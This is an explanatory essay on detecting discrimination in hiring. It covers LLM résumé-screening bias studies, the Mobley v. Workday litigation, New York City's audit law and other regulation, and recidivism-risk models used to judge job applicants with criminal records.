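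The researchers then took 300 of the résumés and combined each heading with each set of phrases. With one of the models, Mistral, the full difference was 3.67 percent, of which 1.19 came from the heading and 2.48 from the phrases. A test that changed only the name, title and pronouns would have found about a third of it. With GPT-4o-mini, the phrases raised the men's salaries by about 1 percent, while the heading had no clear effect. The same model had favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test, so an examiner who looked only at names might conclude that it does not disadvantage women. Not all of the difference is clearly unfair, because some employers pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

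Different signals of the same trait can produce different results. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues tested different cues for the same groups in 14.8 million prompts. The cues' effects on the models' responses only partly overlapped, and the choice of cue could reverse the direction of the bias.

An examiner can find a proxy, such as a career gap, by deleting it from a résumé and seeing the decision change. That doesn't settle what to do about it, because the firm may answer that people with long gaps perform worse in the job. If that's true, profit and fairness conflict. Testing the claim requires data on how the people the firm hired performed, which rerunning the model can't provide. A firm that only asked for "good candidates" may never have checked this.

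### Favouring a writer

Examiners can also change details unrelated to race or sex. Many applicants now have a language model write their cover letters, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of model matters. Eleven models wrote letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the applications.

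For each job, the researchers split the candidates into a stronger and a weaker half by the screening model's scores for their CVs alone. They then added the letters and counted how many of the weaker 25 overtook someone in the stronger 25. About 8 percent did when everyone used the same model to write their letters. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This displaced a further 7.3 percent of the stronger candidates, or 1.8 of the 25. "Stronger" here means only that the screening models scored the CVs higher, and none of the candidates had applied for the job.

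Part of the explanation is that some writers match their letters to the job advertisement more reliably than others, and the screening models strongly rewarded close matches when they saw only the letters. Several models also preferred letters they had written themselves.

Discrimination law does little for the displaced candidates, because people who can't pay for a better model aren't a protected group, even if many of them are poor. The employer loses too, since it interviews weaker candidates. But it is unlikely to notice, because it doesn't know which model wrote which letter. Pagan and colleagues point out that its hiring statistics by race and sex wouldn't reveal the problem either.

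## What outsiders can learn about systems in use

The researchers who ran these tests could query the models as often as they liked, because developers sell access to anyone or publish the models. A rejected applicant can't test an employer's system this way. She usually doesn't know which program the employer used, or whether it used one.

Amazon's abandoned hiring program shows how much outsiders' knowledge of a system depends on their access to it. *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) recounts how the company's engineers in Edinburgh built 500 models that searched past résumés for about 50,000 key terms. Within a year they noticed that the system favored men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women's colleges, possibly because it had been trained on mostly male résumés. Ajunwa, a law professor, notes in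 a footnote that the system had quantified the disparity, which discrimination law could potentially address. Kleinberg and colleagues would agree, but only Amazon had the figures showing the disparity. The company dropped the system without announcing it, and the public found out from a Reuters report in October 2018.

### Who holds the evidence

An examiner would need six things to repeat the analysis from the real estate lawsuit on a system that an employer has bought, and they are rarely all in one place.

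| What the examiner needs | What it is for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in the version used at the time | Rerunning an altered application | The vendor, or the developer whose model the vendor rents |
| The settings, such as the cutoff or a written instruction | Reproducing what this employer's applicants faced | The employer, and often the vendor |
| The objective and the training data | Finding out why the model has its preferences | The vendor |
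| Applications and their outcomes | Calculating selection ratios | The employer, though the vendor may store them |
| Applicants' race, sex and age | Calculating selection ratios | The employer, if anyone asked |
| Recruiters' overrides | Separating the software's choices from people's | The employer |

In the real estate story, one firm had all of this and a legal duty to hand it over. Kleinberg and colleagues make this a condition of their whole argument. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* lists what regulators could make firms keep: the choice of outcome, the candidate predictors and the training sample. An employer that switches a vendor's features on and off would also have to record its settings, or nobody could reconstruct what happened to a given applicant.

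Kleinberg and colleagues understandably fear that unregulated programs could make discrimination harder to detect. Lawyers can question a manager under oath, and colleagues may have overheard something, but no equivalent evidence survives if a firm overwrites last year's program.

As Chicago Booth acknowledges, firms will object that storing so much data is expensive and that their methods are proprietary. The cost is real, especially for small employers. Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to keep a model off the internet than to withhold it from a court, since a judge can limit access to the two sides' lawyers and experts.

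### Why a firm might prefer not to know

The results of a test can cost a firm far more than the test itself. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California states that the plaintiff in a disparate impact case about age must show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it, and show that the practice caused it. A firm that has tested its own system and found a selection ratio of 0.7 has already produced much of the evidence she needs. If the firm kept using the system, she can also argue that it knew about the disparity, whereas a firm that never tested can truthfully say it did not know.

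Ajunwa would reverse this incentive by treating an employer's failure to audit its hiring software and correct any disparate impact as initial evidence of intentional discrimination, which the employer would then have to rebut. She borrows the idea from accident law, where neglecting a required precaution can itself establish fault. The proposal stretches the meaning of "intentional" a long way, and it would be hard on a small employer whose vendor refuses to let it run tests. But it addresses the problem that firms currently do better in court if they don't audit their software.

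### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American lawsuit over a screening system began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and every employer had rejected him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application.

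Mobley's résumé also names Morehouse College. The plaintiffs argue that the software could have inferred his race from this, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Karvonen and Marks found that language models do infer race from the college. However, the models they tested favoured Morehouse graduates, so such a signal would not necessarily have hurt Mobley.

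A hundred rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that average chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected a hundred times in a row. But applicants' chances differ enormously, and among so many people, some will have a run like this without any discrimination.

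In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate impact claims proceed. At that stage she had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible. She found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday's software learned from biased data, were enough for the case to continue. Workday had argued that it only supplied software, but Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to that software, which recommended some applicants and rejected others.

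### One system, one question

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for people aged 40 and over to sue together over age discrimination. The group covers those who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied an employment recommendation. Workday objected that its customers used the tools differently and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that the applicants had all allegedly faced the same recommendation system, and that the question of whether it disadvantages older people has the same answer for all of them.

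Wal-Mart had defeated a joint lawsuit in 2011 largely because it left pay and promotion to local managers. Lin quoted a passage from that ruling that would let applicants sue together if they had all faced the same biased test. This supports the claim that software exposes what managers' discretion hides, because a shared system gave thousands of unconnected applicants a common question to put to a court.

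The permission did not mean Lin thought the answer was yes. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a "low bar", and meeting it only means that the court approves a notice inviting others to join. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

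The age claims could still fail for a reason unrelated to the software. Workday contends that the federal age discrimination law doesn't give job applicants the protection the plaintiffs need, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have read it similarly. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

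### Evidence the plaintiffs could not get

Workday tests its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Beeler accepted that the tests had some value as evidence (Favro, *AI Governance*). But Workday had shown the results only to people who needed them for legal advice, and disclosing them might have revealed its lawyers' thinking.

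In a statement that The American Bazaar quoted in June, Workday said it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". The plaintiffs had argued that a company can't advertise its tests and also keep them secret, but Beeler held that mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests exist didn't forfeit the privilege. Outsiders therefore have Workday's assurance but can't see the figures behind it.

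There is a decent case for the privilege. A firm that expected to hand its test results to an opponent might stop testing, and a private test that leads to a repair helps applicants even if they never hear about it. But in the ruling, Beeler relied partly on Workday's statements that the testing served no business purpose and that the company had not given the data to a regulator, so a firm that gave its results to engineers to improve the product might find them harder to keep secret. Lawyers are already treating the decision as a model. Favro suggests that companies restrict such data to counsel and the experts working under them, and Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction.

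The plaintiffs also wanted the applications themselves. These are stored on Workday's platform, but under its standard contract the customer owns them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Beeler concluded that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand and so could not be made to produce it. Some of the employers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had already told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution.

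The law is only partly to blame for the missing evidence. Better lawyers might have learned more, or at least learned it sooner. In January 2026, Judge Lin said the plaintiffs' lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel" (Elletson, 2026, *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class*). According to a court order published by Justia, they seemed not to have reviewed, or even downloaded, whole volumes of documents for months. They had also failed to file a further brief that Beeler requested on the bias tests and customer data.

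Beeler did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, the annual counts of staff by race, sex and job category that large employers file with the EEOC. Workday uses its own tools to hire, so the reports might show what it knew about disparities. Less than a month later, on 22 June, Lin struck out the plaintiffs' theory that Workday was liable for its own hiring, because they had added it without permission.

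The rest of the June ruling mostly helped the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, a company that takes part in hiring on an employer's behalf can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave, which are proxies much like the career gap that a name test misses.

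### Workday's reply

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It said two companies had built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data. It also said each customer chooses which tools to switch on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

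If that is right, Lin's single question becomes thousands of separate questions. A tool could affect older applicants very differently at an employer that ignores it than at one that follows it closely. Workday also said there was no evidence that its tools had scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation.

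Workday is less persuasive when it points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The people who made them joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both groups whatever the software did. It would be more informative to check whether the share of older applicants reaching an interview fell after employers switched a feature on. That requires employers' records that include applicants' ages.

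Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years of litigation have revealed a fair amount about how the tools work. Candidate Skills Match, for example, extracts skills from a job posting and a résumé and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court has made no finding on whether any of the tools disadvantages anyone. The experts in the real estate lawsuit could rerun the plaintiff's application, while the two sides in Mobley's case still dispute whether the software ever scored most of the people suing.

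### New York City's published audits

A law can also require firms to publish test results before anybody sues. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The summary gives selection rates and selection ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined.

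These figures are useful, but they cover only a small part of what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted examiners to see. The law doesn't require employers to publish the tool's objective or training data, or auditors to rerun applications with one detail changed. The figures also omit age and disability, both at issue in Mobley's case. And because the law sets no minimum ratio, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

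The city's rules let auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities at individual employers. If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women at one employer, and the reverse at another, the disadvantaged sex has a selection ratio of 0.6 at each. With equal numbers applying to both employers, the disparities cancel out and the pooled ratio is 1.0. Kline and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in their experiment with large companies.

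*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also points out that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected and analysed audits conducted under the law. The problem areas they list include the reliability of the data and which demographic groups the tests cover. They work for an auditing company that has built software for complying with the law, so they have some interest in more thorough rules.

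Most employers seem to publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may be exempt, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so, and one whose audit turned out badly has a reason to decide that it doesn't. An outsider can't tell from a website whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

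The city agency responsible for enforcement has done little to find out. It reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. Auditors from the state comptroller's office looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to their December 2025 audit. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a program they don't know exists. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but these have little effect if companies don't expect to pay them.

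### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the duty that Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. It classes hiring software as high-risk, so vendors must document how they designed and trained it and build it to log its operation. Employers must keep those logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using such a system. Regulators, but not the public, can demand the documentation. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 because the technical standards were not ready. Six months is also rather short, given that the age claims in Mobley's case reach back to 2020.

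California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. They also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant sues. The testing provision is a milder version of Ajunwa's proposal, because a court may hold the absence of testing against an employer but doesn't have to treat it as a sign of intent.

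Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law known as SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls the provision the strictest of its kind in any US state. Without such a rule, an employer can blame the vendor's software while the vendor says, as Workday does, that the employer made the decision. The provision makes it harder for employers to escape responsibility, but it doesn't give applicants evidence that discrimination took place.

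### The federal retreat from measurement

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. But in April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, which claims like his rely on. The EEOC then instructed its staff to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September. Private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue, but applicants now have to pay for their own lawyers or find some who will work for a share of the winnings.

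According to the order, disparate impact rules push employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid being sued, which is itself discrimination. This concern has some merit because a manager worried about a lawsuit might quietly make illegal swaps like the six that would get the sales firm past the four-fifths rule. But a firm could also look for a lawful remedy, such as a better objective, and it would have no reason to look if it had never measured the gap.

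Two further proposals would reduce what employers record. One, from July 2026, would end the EEO-1 reports. These reports count employees rather than applicants, so they provide little information about any particular screening system. But they are among the few documents that Mobley's lawyers persuaded a judge to make Workday hand over, and they are valuable partly because the company had to compile them whether or not it wanted the information.

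The other proposal, to withdraw the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection, went to the White House for review in October. Under the guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule, employers should keep records of how each selection method affects applicants by race and sex. The EEOC has already withdrawn its guidance on criminal records. Without the selection guidelines, employers could still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for gaps that they had no federal guideline to measure. An employer concerned only with legal risk might then measure less, for the same reasons that firms are already reluctant to test.

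### Whose decision is it?

Workday's defence depends on recruiters making their own decisions. Where employers keep records of overrides, researchers can check how often recruiters reject the software's advice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs a computerised test. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Some managers do depart from a program's advice, though these firms would have done better if their managers had followed it.

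People may also follow biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. The candidates were similarly qualified, and their names and memberships indicated their race. Participants who worked alone, or with an unbiased system, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. In some conditions the bias influenced even people who thought poorly of the recommendations.

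These participants were not professional recruiters, who may be more sceptical, and they didn't have to work with the people they chose. But even if recruiters followed a tool less often, it would still be hard to say what an audit should test. Suppose a tool recommends 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, while recruiters judging for themselves would select half of each group. At an employer where recruiters follow the tool nine times in ten and otherwise use their own judgment, 59 percent of men and 41 percent of women get through, a selection ratio of 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule. At an employer where they follow it half the time, the figures are 55 and 45 percent, and the same tool passes with a ratio of 0.82.

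An examiner with access to the tool could discover its bias toward men by rerunning applications through it. To learn how much that bias affected hiring, she would also need the recruiters' decisions. She cannot rerun those decisions, and she cannot rely on the recruiters' own accounts of whether the tool influenced them.

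## What a risk model shows about old criminal records

Employers reveal little about their screening systems, but researchers don't need their help to check one common reason for rejecting applicants. Many firms turn away people with criminal records because they expect them to reoffend. State governments keep data on who has reoffended, so researchers can estimate the risk and compare it with how firms respond to it.

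### A cheap way to avoid a small risk

A firm with plenty of applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting everyone who has a record. It avoids a small chance of theft or violence and hires the next person on the list. The applicant and the public bear most of the harm. *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, by Lundquist, Pager and Strader, cites a trial in New York City in which people who started work within three months of leaving prison were about 22 percent less likely to get a new conviction within three years, a benefit that doesn't go to the employers who hire them.

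A blanket ban excludes a lot of people. According to RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024), 46 percent of 35-year-old American men who were looking for work in 2018 had an adult conviction for a non-traffic offence. Employers become less strict when workers are scarce. Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2023), in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, found that 39 percent of businesses on a staffing platform would accept workers with records, and 68 percent would if their jobs were hard to fill.

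The law on negligent hiring gives firms another reason for caution. A US employer that doesn't take reasonable care in choosing staff can be liable if an employee hurts a customer or colleague or causes them to lose property. *Criminal background and job performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) notes that courts will generally admit the employee's criminal record as evidence of negligence, and that private insurers won't cover such an employee against misconduct. So if two employees commit the same assault, the victim has a stronger case against the employer of the one with a record. A manager who rejects a good worker faces no such danger, because nobody finds out how well that person would have done the job.

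It is unclear how often employers lose these cases. BioMed Central's *Criminal background and job performance*, a blog post about the study by Minor and colleagues, reports that employers mainly fear large judgments over violent acts, but that no systematic evidence supports this fear. But rare, expensive events are hard to count, so the lack of evidence may not reassure a cautious employer much.

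### How quickly the risk falls

The criminologist Shawn Bushway recalls in *The Accidental Expert* that an appeals court wanted to know whether people with a criminal record ever become as safe as people without one. He, Megan Kurlychek and Robert Brame tried to answer that question in *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), using data on people born in Philadelphia. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Megan Kurlychek*, they found that the two groups' risks became similar after six or seven years but did not match.

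Studies of this kind follow too few people to measure small risks precisely. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used a much larger group, the roughly 88,000 people whom police in New York State arrested for the first time as adults in 1980. For each later year they calculated:

risk in year t = people arrested again in year t / people with no new arrest before year t

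This is the figure an employer needs, because it describes only people who have stayed out of trouble so far. Blumstein and Nakamura then looked for when the risk fell to that of the general population of the same age. The table shows how many years this took.

| First arrest | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

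These waits are short partly because the comparison is with the general population, which includes people whom the police arrest repeatedly. The yearly risk at the crossing point was still about 10 percent. Among people with no arrests, it was below 3 percent even at age 16. The risk for people with an old arrest approached this lower level but was still above it even after 20 years.

An employer who compares applicants with people who have never been arrested therefore has to decide how much extra risk to accept. If the employer accepts a yearly risk up to five percentage points higher, someone first arrested at 18 for a property crime qualifies after 4.8 years, and someone first arrested at that age for a violent crime qualifies after 8. If the employer accepts less extra risk, applicants qualify later. Many background checks go back seven years, and Blumstein and Nakamura knew of no analysis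 behind that number. With a risk curve, someone can calculate how much extra risk a seven-year rule allows and ask whether the firm meant to accept that much.

The New York figures are probably a little too favourable because they miss arrests in other states. They also include arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, and they cover people who lived through a period of unusually high crime.

### Measuring risk on the day of the check

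The average risk among people with no new conviction can fall over time even if nobody changes. Suppose half of 1,000 people have a 20 percent chance of a new conviction every year and the other half have a 2 percent chance. In the first year, the average risk is 11 percent. After ten years, most of the high-risk half have a new conviction, and the average risk among everyone without one is only 4 percent. Ten clean years are therefore good evidence that a person belongs to the low-risk half. Real people also tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older, which lowers the risk further.

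A risk estimate made at the time of conviction doesn't account for any of this. Judges and parole boards need an estimate at that point, but an employer may run a background check many years later. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed the reset principle in *Providing Another Chance*, under which a tool for background checks must estimate the risk at the date of the check.

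The method comes from medicine, where researchers estimate how many patients will survive past a given date. Here "survival" means going without a new conviction. In North Carolina, about 75 percent of people with a first conviction had no second one within ten years. Suppose that 86 percent had none within three years and 78 percent had none within seven. On the day of conviction, the risk over the next three years is 14 percent. For someone who applies for a job after seven years without a new conviction, the risk over the next three years is 3/78, or about 4 percent, because 75 of every 78 such people will reach ten years without one.

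Bushway and colleagues built a model that makes this calculation for many kinds of criminal history, using North Carolina conviction data on more than a million people. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), a summary of the work, lists five conditions for a sound model:

- It should cover people with records who are not in prison.
- It should use convictions rather than arrests.
- It needs at least ten years of data.
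- Its estimates should match real rates, so that about 30 of every 1,000 people with an estimated risk of 3 percent get a new conviction.
- The builders should test it on people whose data they didn't use to build it.

The North Carolina model matched the real rates well. After enough time without a conviction, even people with the highest initial risk reached levels similar to those of people with the lowest.

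These findings are consistent with the familiar statistic that more than half of released prisoners get a new conviction within three years. Yearly release statistics count people who go in and out of prison repeatedly, but count someone who goes once only once, and they leave out the many people with convictions who never go to prison. In RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026), 80 percent of people with records in a group of five states did not reoffend within a decade. The figure was 66 percent in two states with higher reoffending rates.

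### What the risk costs the firm

RAND also gives yearly figures for someone whose first conviction was for a misdemeanour at age 22. To turn them into money, suppose that each new conviction costs the employer $20,000, and compare the applicant with someone who has a 2 percent risk:

extra expected loss = (applicant's risk − baseline risk) × loss per incident

| Years since conviction | Yearly risk | Extra expected loss |
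|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | $200 |
| 2 | 2.5% | $100 |
| 3 | 3.0% | $200 |
| 5 | 2.0% | $0 |
| 7 | 1.7% | −$60 |
| 9 | 1.6% | −$80 |

The decline is slightly uneven, but after five years the record adds nothing to the expected loss, and after nine years the applicant is a slightly better risk than the baseline. Even in the first year, the extra $200 is less than one percent of a $30,000 salary.

The first-year result depends heavily on the invented loss. If the firm sends staff into the homes of elderly people and an incident would cost it $1 million, a one-year-old record adds $10,000 to the expected cost. In the ninth year, if incidents are equally serious in both groups, a larger loss only makes the applicant with the old record look better.

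The risk of reconviction, measured against this baseline, can't justify a screening system that still marks down this applicant in year nine. The firm might have another reason, such as a belief that people with records do worse work or that a jury would blame it for hiring one, but it would have to say so. An examiner could test for this mistake by changing only the conviction date and rerunning the application. The score can't change if the system records only whether an applicant has a conviction.

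### Compared with whom?

The 2 percent baseline is RAND's figure for people with no convictions. RAND uses it to compare a 30-year-old who has gone eight years without a new conviction to a 20-year-old who has no convictions. This comparison makes the older applicant look better, because people commit fewer crimes after about age 20 whether or not they have a record. Other baselines give different answers for the same nine-year-old conviction, as this table shows, but only the first rate in the table is real.

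| Baseline | Yearly risk | Extra expected loss in year nine |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-olds with no convictions | 2.0% | −$80 |
| People of the same age with no convictions | 0.5% | $220 |
| All applicants for the job | 1.5% | $20 |
| The firm's current staff | 1.0% | $120 |

A firm that cares only about profit should compare the applicant with the person it would otherwise hire. For a warehouse that mostly attracts 20-year-olds, RAND's comparison is about right. A firm choosing between two 31-year-olds should use the second row, where the old record still counts slightly against the applicant.

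If a firm hires 20-year-olds without worrying about their 2 percent risk, it seems unfair to worry about a 1.6 percent risk in someone with a record. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on provisional employees with and without records. The usual standards for an acceptable risk of arrest, which come from studies like Blumstein and Nakamura's, were so strict that many employees without records failed them.

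DeWitt and colleagues suggest setting a risk limit that most staff without records would meet and applying it to everyone. The standards they tried didn't raise the employer's risk above what it already accepted from people without records. These standards cleared a sizable minority of people with records, probably far more than a blanket ban would, but still excluded most of them. A firm would also have trouble applying such a standard to people without records, because predictions for them would rely on facts such as age and sex, and using sex would be disparate treatment.

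RAND disagrees somewhat with Blumstein and Nakamura about how much the type of crime matters. RAND says it adds little once an employer knows how long ago the last conviction was, how many there were and how old the applicant is. But Blumstein and Nakamura found that in New York, people first arrested for robbery at 18 took about twice as long to reach the general population's risk as people first arrested for burglary at the same age. The two offences differed mostly in the first ten years, so the type of crime matters less for very old records.

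### Is reconviction the right objective?

A model that predicts reconviction doesn't predict what most employers want to know. It counts a conviction for a bar fight outside work but misses an employee who steals from the till and is fired without going to court. It also leaves out everything else an employer wants from a worker.

Minor and colleagues studied 10,699 people hired for customer service and sales jobs, mostly in call centres. The jobs lasted 169 days on average. Employees with criminal records stayed about 19 days longer than others at the same firm and location, and they were less likely to quit. Replacing a worker cost about $4,000, so longer stays saved employers money.

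The results were less favourable in sales, where employees with records were about 34 percent more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct. About 6 percent of all sales employees lost their jobs this way, so the difference is roughly two people in a hundred. "Misconduct" here can mean anything from a crime to swearing or frequent absence. BioMed Central roughly estimates that hiring a salesperson with a record added $43 in theft costs and saved $746 in turnover costs. This leaves out the rare disaster that employers say they fear most.

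These employers were less likely to hire people with records than similar applicants without them, so those they hired may have been unusually good. Part of the advantage may also depend on other firms rejecting people with records. Minor and colleagues suggest that employees with records quit less because they have fewer alternatives or because they are grateful. If every firm hired them, they might leave as often as anyone else.

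The US military sometimes admits people with felony records, which provides evidence from a wider range of jobs. Lundquist and colleagues followed 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. UMass Amherst, where Lundquist works, reports that those with felony records were 32 percent more likely to become sergeants than similar recruits without them. They were also slightly more likely to be discharged for breaking the law (6.6 percent compared with 5 percent). The military had reviewed each person's offence, references and qualifications, and recruits live under much closer supervision than call-centre staff. The study is therefore better evidence for careful screening than for hiring without screening.

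The timing of background checks on the staffing platform happened to avoid some of the selection problem. The platform started a check only when it matched a worker with a first job, and about 5 percent of workers with records finished that job before the results came back. Cullen and colleagues found that these workers earned five stars on 87 percent of their jobs, compared with 86 percent for other workers. Three percent of their jobs ended in a low rating or a no-show, compared with 5 percent for other workers. One short job is weak evidence of how somebody will behave over several years, but nobody had picked these workers for having especially reassuring records.

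A firm could train its own model on tenure, sales or dismissals instead of reconviction. But if it has always rejected people with records, it has no data on how they perform, so it can't use the model to learn whether rejecting them is a mistake.

### Convictions and policing

Conviction data also reflect where the police look. Suppose 4 percent of people in each of two groups commit an offence every year, but the police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The yearly conviction rates are 2 percent and 1 percent. A model trained on these data will predict convictions accurately but be wrong about how often people in each group offend, much like the health program that used spending to measure need.

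The reset principle doesn't remove this bias. Someone who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to get a new conviction than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way, and a new conviction restarts the count of clean years. Bushway and colleagues accept that any tool built on their model could reproduce the unfairness of the justice system, and say developers must deal with this before employers use one. They also say the firm's cutoff can introduce further bias, so they want policymakers to help set it.

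They also argue that critics should compare such a tool with what employers do now. Even an imperfect tool could give more chances to people the present system is biased against. This is a strong reply when the alternative is a blanket ban, which relies on the same convictions and also ignores the clean years. It is weaker when the alternative is an employer who never asks about records or who looks at each case sympathetically. A precise-looking risk score might make this employer more cautious.

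### The price of a second chance

Employers' choices can reveal how large they think the risk is. Cullen and colleagues asked 1,095 hiring managers on the staffing platform whether they would accept workers with records on various terms. The answers could determine who would be able to take their jobs later, so the managers had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers described a firm's profit from such a worker as:

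profit = output − wage − chance of an incident × uninsured loss

A wage subsidy lowers the second term, and insurance lowers the last term. The table shows the share of businesses that would accept workers with criminal records under each offer.

| Offer | Businesses willing |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39% |
| Insurance for damage up to $5,000 | 51% |
| One satisfactory job already done on the platform | 50% |
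| The platform pays the whole wage | 54% |
| No arrest or conviction in the past year | 60% |
| No arrest or conviction in the past seven years | 80% |

The $5,000 insurance had about the same effect as an 80 percent wage subsidy, which is worth $96 over an eight-hour day for a typical job at $15 an hour. An employer who cared only about average costs would value the two equally if the chance of a $5,000 incident were 96/5,000, or 1.9 percent, every working day. One full-time worker would then cause almost five such incidents a year, while RAND puts the chance of any new conviction in the first year after a misdemeanour at 3 percent. The managers probably don't believe the risk is that high. Cullen and colleagues suggest that they may dislike risk or misjudge it, and some may not respond much to money, since 46 percent turned down free labour.

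At least part of the explanation is that the managers underestimated how well workers with records performed. Telling them the true share of five-star ratings these workers received raised their willingness to accept them by about six points. The managers also responded strongly to the age of the record, which suggests that many would abandon a blanket ban if somebody separated old convictions from recent ones. But the type of crime also mattered a great deal, and only 6 percent would accept people with a violent felony conviction.

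In *Direct incentives may increase employment of people with criminal records*, Bushway, Pickett and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 hiring managers about 14,000 invented applicants. A $2,400 tax credit and $25,000 of insurance against employee dishonesty worked best. Protection from negligent-hiring lawsuits did less, which is surprising if employers fear lawsuits most. The incentives compensated employers for the risk without improving the managers' opinion of the applicants. The managers didn't have to hire anyone, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

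RAND argues that the public should pay for such incentives because the public benefits when people with records work and commit fewer crimes. The federal government already offers employers $5,000 of insurance through its Federal Bonding Program, but the program issued only 1,691 policies in a recent year. Cullen and colleagues suspect that many employers don't know about it or find it hard to use. After the experiment, the staffing platform itself began offering up to $1 million of insurance, and by August 2021 it had opened more than 12,000 jobs to workers with records.

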